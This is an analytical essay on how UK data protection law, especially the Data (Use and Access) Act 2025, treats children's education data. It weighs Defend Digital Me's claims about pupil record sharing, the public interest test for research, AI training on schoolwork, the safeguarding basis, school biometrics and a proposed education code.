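Some of the most troubling uses of pupil data were not research, and were far from the purpose parents had in mind. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions began requesting pupil records from the Department for Education (DfE), and the two departments agreed to match them against Universal Credit claims to detect fraud. The Home Office has asked for matches on nearly 7,200 people and received data on more than 1,800, according to Defend Digital Me's reading of the DfE's published list of data shares from July 2015 to July 2024. Lord Knight, a former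 schools minister, credited the group when he told the Lords in December 2024 that parents did not expect their children's data to be used to check benefit claims. Research exemptions authorised neither use, and narrowing them would not have stopped either.

Defend Digital Me cites the *Bara* ruling for the principle that public bodies must tell people before passing their data to each other. The EU's Court of Justice made the ruling in 2015, though the group attributes it to a human rights court. Romania's tax authority had sent self-employed people's income details to the health insurance fund without informing them. The ruling is a good authority against secret transfers for benefit checks but a poor one against clause 77, because the EU directive that the court applied already had an exception for research where informing people would take disproportionate effort.

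The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) carried out a compulsory audit of the Department for Education (DfE) in 2020, after complaints from Defend Digital Me and the human rights group Liberty. It made 139 recommendations, more than 60% of them urgent or high priority. It found that the DfE was not meeting the first data protection principle, which requires data use to be lawful, fair and transparent, and that it relied too heavily on public task as a lawful basis. Many parents and pupils did not know about the school census or which of its questions were optional. The ICO published only a summary of the audit. Defend Digital Me said the DfE was still not properly informing families five years later.

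A February 2018 Survation poll for the group supports this. Of 1,004 parents of state school pupils in England, 69% said nobody had told them that the DfE might give their children's data to third parties. Some may have received a notice and forgotten it, and the poll is now old, but the ICO's findings two years later make the result easy to believe.

In Scotland, a 2021–22 survey of pupils' health and well-being asked some of them about sexual experience. Sixteen of the 32 councils withdrew. The group reports that parents were later furious to find the answers available to outside researchers, because they had thought the data was for local authorities. Like most of the group's cases, this one arose under the old rules. It is evidence that the research exemptions were already too wide, or that public bodies explained them badly, but only indirect evidence against the Bill.

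Under what is now the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, councils register children who are not in school, including those educated at home, and can pass named data to the DfE. Defend Digital Me warned that the definition of research in clause 67 would then allow the DfE to give that data to companies for commercial research. The definition alone would not allow this, because the DfE would also need a separate power to share the data. However, ministers created such a power for school pupils by changing regulations, so home-educating parents have some reason to worry that a future government will do the same for their children's data.

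### The public interest test

Peers tried to narrow the definition of research. As introduced, clause 67 required only public health studies to be in the public interest. In January 2025 the Lords voted for Viscount Colville's amendment to the Bill, which extended that requirement to all scientific research.

Support for Colville's amendment did not follow consistent party lines. As a Conservative minister, Viscount Camrose had taken the DPDI Bill through the Lords with much the same definition of research. In opposition, he signed the amendment in committee and proposed removing commercial work from the definition. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron wanted to go further for schools, requiring education research using children's data to be in the public interest and opt-in.

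Chris Bryant, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Commons, moved to remove the public interest test at committee stage in March 2025. Ministers argued that it would burden researchers, who may not know at the start whether fundamental research will ever be useful to the public. Defend Digital Me asked MPs to keep the test, calling it a safeguard against handing children's data to AI companies, but MPs removed it. In May peers proposed a softer test, tied to ethical and professional standards, and MPs rejected that too. The Act therefore requires only public health studies to be in the public interest, as the original Bill did.

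The test would have been useful, but less so than the group suggested. It would have ruled out research that served only a company's own interests, but a company training an AI maths tutor could plausibly argue that better maths teaching is in the public interest. Special category data was also already subject to a version of the test. The opt-in for education research would have given parents far more control. It would also have made some good research much harder, because studies of a whole year group become less reliable if the families who opt in differ from those who do not.

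### Schoolwork, copyright and AI

Pupils usually own the copyright in their essays, though not in their attendance records, so a company that wants to copy an essay to train AI may need permission. In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Defend Digital Me's February 2025 briefing on the consultation argued that children's work should be opt-in. The group had in mind the DfE's "content store" of teaching materials and pupils' work for companies building AI tools.

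An opt-out is much easier for a publisher with a legal department to use than for a nine-year-old. In its March briefing to MPs, Defend Digital Me suggested a practical alternative in which parents could record their choices in the apps that schools already use to communicate with them, and the DfE would receive those choices along with the data. The group did not estimate the cost, but the proposal would weaken the argument that contacting families takes too much effort.

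The government's own research supported the group's position on consent. In August 2024, the DfE and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a study of parents' and pupils' views on AI in education. Participants thought parents and pupils should have the final say over the use of pupils' work and data, and most parents described an opt-in system. Trust in technology companies was "extremely limited". The sample was small, so the study is better evidence of how people reason about the question than of how many hold each view.

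In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option on copyright and AI, and it proposed no immediate change to the law. Under DfE guidance, schools should not let pupils' original work be used to train generative AI unless the copyright owner, or a parent if the pupil is under 18, has given permission or a copyright exception applies.

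## Safeguarding powers, biometrics and a code for schools

The DUA Bill created a recognised legitimate interest for safeguarding vulnerable people, including all children. Defend Digital Me asked MPs to remove it because controllers could use it without first weighing the child's interests. The Bill did drop that check, but Defend Digital Me was wrong to say that people would also lose the right to object. State schools can rarely use the new basis.

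### The safeguarding condition

A controller that relies on a recognised legitimate interest must show that it needs the data for a purpose listed in Annex 1 of the UK GDPR. The list in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* covers requests from bodies that need data for a public task, national and public security, emergencies, crime, and safeguarding vulnerable people. Everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable. An adult counts only if the controller has reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support, are suffering or at risk of neglect or harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. Safeguarding includes protecting someone's "physical, mental or emotional well-being" and can relate to "a type of individual" as well as one person.

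Unlike ordinary legitimate interests, the new basis has no balancing test. The ICO's *Safeguarding condition*, part of its guidance on the new basis, gives the example of a youth club leader who sees signs that a child is being neglected at home. The charity that runs the club can tell the council's child protection team without a balancing test. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, supported the change because it would spare organisations a "lengthy balancing test".

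The charity would have passed the old test easily. The change matters more in doubtful cases, such as when a messaging company wants to scan every teenager's private conversations to protect their emotional well-being. The company no longer has to weigh the teenagers' privacy against that aim, but it must still show that the scanning is necessary. The ICO takes "necessary" to mean more than useful, and on its reading the company must act in a "targeted and proportionate way". A strict regulator could therefore block much of what the balancing test would have blocked.

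Defend Digital Me told MPs that vital interests, the lawful basis for using personal data to protect someone's life, already covered urgent cases. It does cover a child in immediate danger, but may not cover the neglected child at the youth club. The better reply to ministers was that the ordinary legitimate interests basis already allowed the charity to act.

The group also complained that controllers would not have to assess whether anyone was vulnerable, and could apply the label to whole categories of people such as "the elderly". This is wrong for adults, because old age alone does not meet the definition and the ICO expects controllers to document why they consider an adult at risk. The group was right about children, since the law treats everyone under 18 as vulnerable whatever their circumstances.

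Defend Digital Me also feared that the condition would never end, so that a company could keep using data collected from children once they were adults. The wording does not support this, because the condition applies only while the data is necessary to safeguard a vulnerable individual. The ICO tells organisations to plan for a child's eighteenth birthday, after which they must show that the person is an adult at risk or find another lawful basis. But the Act sets no date for a review, and a careless controller may keep using the data after the condition no longer applies.

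The group drafted two amendments to address these problems. One would have required a controller to assess a person's vulnerability, make the assessment available to them before using their data, and do so again at least once a year. The other would have ended the condition when the person stopped being vulnerable. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2024) records that peers had already discussed similar ideas.

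The first amendment would have worked badly for child protection, because the youth club leader would have had to offer the child a written assessment before calling the council, and a neglectful parent might have read it. In the Lords debate, a peer arguing for openness accepted that in an emergency people might have to find out later. The second amendment mostly restated what the condition already implied. The yearly review was the most useful part of either amendment, and it would have worked without the advance notice.

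### The right to object and school monitoring software

The group's most serious mistake was to tell MPs that "the right to object / opt out of that processing is removed". Section 70 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* extends that right to the new basis by adding the basis to Article 21. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* confirms that people can object. If someone objects, the controller must stop the processing unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests, and it cannot just repeat that its interest is a recognised one. It must also tell people which basis and which condition it relies on, with limited exceptions.

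In effect, a controller still has to weigh the interests of anyone who objects, but people who never object lose this protection. They are likely to include most young children.

The group's main example was software that monitors what pupils do on their devices, at home as well as at school. The group said five leading firms in England confirmed in 2025 that staff at some providers could see nude images and other highly sensitive material from children's devices. It also described a Birmingham technical college that put always-on cameras and microphones in all 28 of its classrooms. Parents at a primary school with the same kind of system told the group the school had not consulted them or assessed the risks before it began recording. They said the school had also told them they could not object.

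These accounts are disturbing, but they have little to do with the new condition. A public authority cannot rely on a recognised legitimate interest to perform its own tasks, as the ICO's *When can we use recognised legitimate interest?* explains. State schools could not use ordinary legitimate interests for those tasks either. They would normally monitor pupils as a public task or to meet a legal obligation, and a software company that only follows a school's instructions relies on the school's lawful basis. If the primary school was relying on public task, it was wrong under both the old law and the new to tell parents that they could not object.

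The condition could matter more in private schools, or if a monitoring company wanted to use pupils' messages to improve its own product. The company might argue that better detection protects children as a "type of individual". It would still have to show that it needed the messages, and meet a further condition for any that contained special category data.

### The power to extend the list and the EU's decision

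Ministers can add purposes to the list by regulations. Defend Digital Me said this would bypass parliamentary scrutiny. That overstates it, because both Houses must approve the regulations, although they almost never refuse. In March 2024, while in opposition, Baroness Jones objected to a similar power, telling peers there was "no strong reason for needing that extra power".

Her government kept the power but narrowed it. Any new purpose must be necessary for one of the public objectives in Article 23 of the UK GDPR. These include preventing crime and protecting public health, but also the country's important economic interests, so the limit is fairly loose. In January 2025, the government added a duty for ministers to consider, before changing the list, that children merit specific protection (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Clement-Jones wanted to remove the power.

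The power had implications for trade as well as privacy. Organisations can send personal data freely from the EU to the UK only while the European Commission considers UK protection adequate, meaning "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but not necessarily identical. Delbos-Corfield, Bricmont and colleagues (2023) asked the Commission about the DPDI Bill in *Reform of UK data protection framework*, on behalf of a group of Green MEPs. The Commission replied on 2 August 2023 that some proposals raised questions about the level of protection, including the power to recognise new interests "without any limitation and without the need for a balancing" against people's rights.

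Defend Digital Me quoted this warning to MPs in March 2025 and argued that the DUA Bill put adequacy in doubt, but by then ministers had limited the power. The Commission also had other worries. Reynders (2023), in *Reply from Commissioner Reynders to LIBE Committee Chair DPDI Bill*, a letter sent later that August, gave the regulator's independence as his example of a problem.

The European Commission renewed its approval on 19 December 2025. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), it acknowledged that the new basis has no balancing test but found the limits on it sufficient. Controllers can use the basis only for listed public-interest purposes, not commercial ones, and public authorities cannot use it for their own tasks. Ministers must consult the ICO before changing the list. Open Rights Group (2025) had criticised the new basis in its analysis of the draft decision.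 According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, also had concerns, especially about the use of the new basis for national security and defence.

The European Commission announced in *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025) that the renewal lasts until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. The group's warning about adequacy has therefore not come true. But the Commission judged UK law as a whole against EU law, and could approve it even if British children had lost some protection.

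The ICO published its final guidance on the new basis on 23 March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). By then, organisations had been able to use the basis for more than six weeks.

### Fingerprints and faces in schools

Some schools scan pupils' fingerprints or faces, often for lunch payments. In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 has stricter rules for this than general data protection law. A school needs written consent from at least one parent of any pupil under 18, and cannot go ahead if another parent objects. The pupil can also refuse, whatever the parents want. The school must then offer a reasonable alternative, such as a card.

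Under the 2012 Act, consent does not expire when a pupil leaves the school. Defend Digital Me told MPs that parents often consent when a child is 10 or 11 and about to start secondary school, and that companies may still hold the biometric data long after the child has left. It proposed that consent should end when a pupil comes off the school's roll. Every company holding the pupil's data would then have a month to destroy it and confirm this in writing to the school's data protection officer, and the child would be able to see the confirmation.

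This was probably the group's best amendment. The UK GDPR already requires organisations to delete data they no longer need, but it sets no deadline, and a former pupil has little chance of finding out whether a canteen supplier has complied. A school has no obvious reason to keep a fingerprint used in the canteen after the pupil has left. The group gave no evidence of how much old data companies hold, and only suggested that many MPs might find their own or their children's data there. Parliament did not add the clause to the Act.

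Its figures on the scale of the problem are harder to rely on. The group estimated "likely unlawful adoption or use" of fingerprint and facial recognition systems in around 75% of UK secondary schools. It cited *The State of Biometrics*, a 2022 report by Pippa King and Jen Persson, but did not explain to MPs how it had reached the figure. It may have meant the much weaker claim that 75% of schools use the technology and some of them do so unlawfully.

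The group's 2018 Survation poll fits the weaker claim better. Among parents who said their child's school used biometrics, 38% said the school had not offered them a choice. Those parents are only part of the sample, but the figure suggests that many schools were ignoring a law passed six years earlier. Schools can also break the rules by offering no alternative to biometrics. One seems to have done so in a notice the group quotes, which said that pupils on free school meals "need to be signed up to the biometric system" to keep getting lunch.

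In July 2024 the ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for unlawfully introducing facial recognition in its canteen. The school had not assessed the risks beforehand, and had at first assumed that parents consented unless they returned an opt-out slip. A reprimand is a formal criticism without a fine. The ICO added that it did not want to "deter other schools from embracing new technologies".

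Defend Digital Me objected that the ICO had not investigated the supplier, which it said was still offering other schools free upgrades from fingerprints to facial recognition. It pointed to tougher action elsewhere in Europe under the GDPR. Sweden's first GDPR fine was for facial recognition in a school. The Polish regulator fined a school in 2020 and banned its canteen fingerprint system, partly because pupils who used it were treated better than those who did not. The French regulator ordered high schools in Nice and Marseille to end their facial recognition programmes.

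A reasonable argument against fining schools is that the money would come out of pupils' education. That argument does not apply to a supplier, which could correct the same mistake in many schools at once.

The group proposed a clause based on recital 57, partly because of the Bill's provisions on identity and age. Under the recital, controllers need not collect extra data to identify someone, but the clause would have banned them from doing so. If a former pupil asked the DfE for her record in the National Pupil Database, officials might need more information to confirm her identity, and the clause could have given them a reason to refuse her request.

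### Eight years of asking for an education code

The ICO already has a statutory Children's code on the design of online services that children are likely to use. It does not apply to schools but may apply to edtech companies, as the ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)* (2023) explains. Defend Digital Me has wanted a separate code for education since the first of the three bills.

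In 2017 Lord Clancarty, a crossbench peer, proposed a code for schools in amendment 117 to the Data Protection Bill. The Labour MPs Liam Byrne, Louise Haigh, Chris Elmore and Darren Jones tried again in the Commons in 2018 with New Clause 16, which did not pass. In 2021 peers debated a code for education after 16, and the wider idea of an education code came up again in 2022 and 2023. Peers proposed a code in amendment 146 in 2024, and Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron, Lord Russell and Lord Knight argued for one in the Lords on 18 December.

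The government gave way on 28 January 2025, when a minister promised the Lords that the government would direct the ICO to write a code. In return, peers did not put their amendments to a vote. *New UK data law*, published by 5Rights, credits the House of Lords with securing the promise. 5Rights, a charity whose honorary president is Baroness Kidron, had long campaigned for a code.

Defend Digital Me thought the promise was vague. In March 2025 it asked MPs to get the minister to set a timetable and confirm that the code would cover all use of data in education and "not only edTech". A code for edtech alone could miss much of what worries the group, including the school census, the DfE's releases of pupil records and perhaps classroom cameras. The group suggested building on guidelines for education that Council of Europe members approved in 2020, which the UK has not put into domestic law.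 It also wanted the code to address automated decisions about children.

Parliament did not write an education code into the Act, but ministers can require one by regulations, as they have done for the ICO's code on AI. In July 2026 the ICO was still discussing the regulations for schools with the government, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* describes the planned code as covering children's personal information in digital systems in educational settings. That could include a school's attendance records or fingerprint scanners as well as apps, but probably not what the DfE does with pupil records after schools have sent them in.

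The best evidence for a code came from the ICO's audits of 28 edtech providers in 2024 and 2025. Schools Week reports that nearly three quarters could not show that their additional uses of children's data were fair, and 70% could not show that the school or child had agreed to them. Some used the data to develop products or train AI, and one sold anonymised profiles for education research. Seventy per cent also failed to record data breaches or followed the wrong procedure for them. MLex's *UK EdTech providers fall short on protecting children’s data, regulator finds* (2026), which covered the release of the ICO's report on 24 June, says that providers were often unaware of their responsibilities. Clear guidance could help to solve that problem.

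The audits covered a small part of an industry that the DfE puts at up to 1,200 businesses in England. They were voluntary, so companies with the most to hide had little reason to take part. According to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*, the ICO received no evidence that the failings had harmed children, and providers accepted 98% of its 596 recommendations. The British Educational Suppliers Association pointed to "substantial evidence of good practice" in the report.

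Jen Persson welcomed the findings but criticised the ICO for not naming the products, since schools cannot tell which ones broke the law. Companies might not volunteer for audits if the ICO named them, but the ICO can also carry out compulsory audits. 5Rights welcomed the ICO's commitment to start work on the code in *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology*.

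### The children's higher protection duty

Baroness Kidron also secured section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026. It requires providers of online services that children are likely to use to consider "children's higher protection matters" when they decide how to protect personal data. These are how best to protect and support children using the service, the fact that children merit specific protection, and their different needs at different ages. Preventive and counselling services, such as helplines, are exempt.

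The duty, which the ICO can enforce, gives legal force to part of recital 38. A company that offers the same privacy settings to a seven-year-old and a 16-year-old may now have to justify them. But the duty only requires companies to take these matters into account, so a company that considers them and still chooses a weak setting may have a defence. The ICO's edtech audits took place before the duty applied, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes, so they don't show whether the duty works.

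The duty may have limited effect in schools. It applies to controllers that provide online services, which excludes schools and the DfE. It also does not directly bind an edtech company that acts only as a school's processor, although pupils usually have less choice about using that company's app than about apps they download at home.
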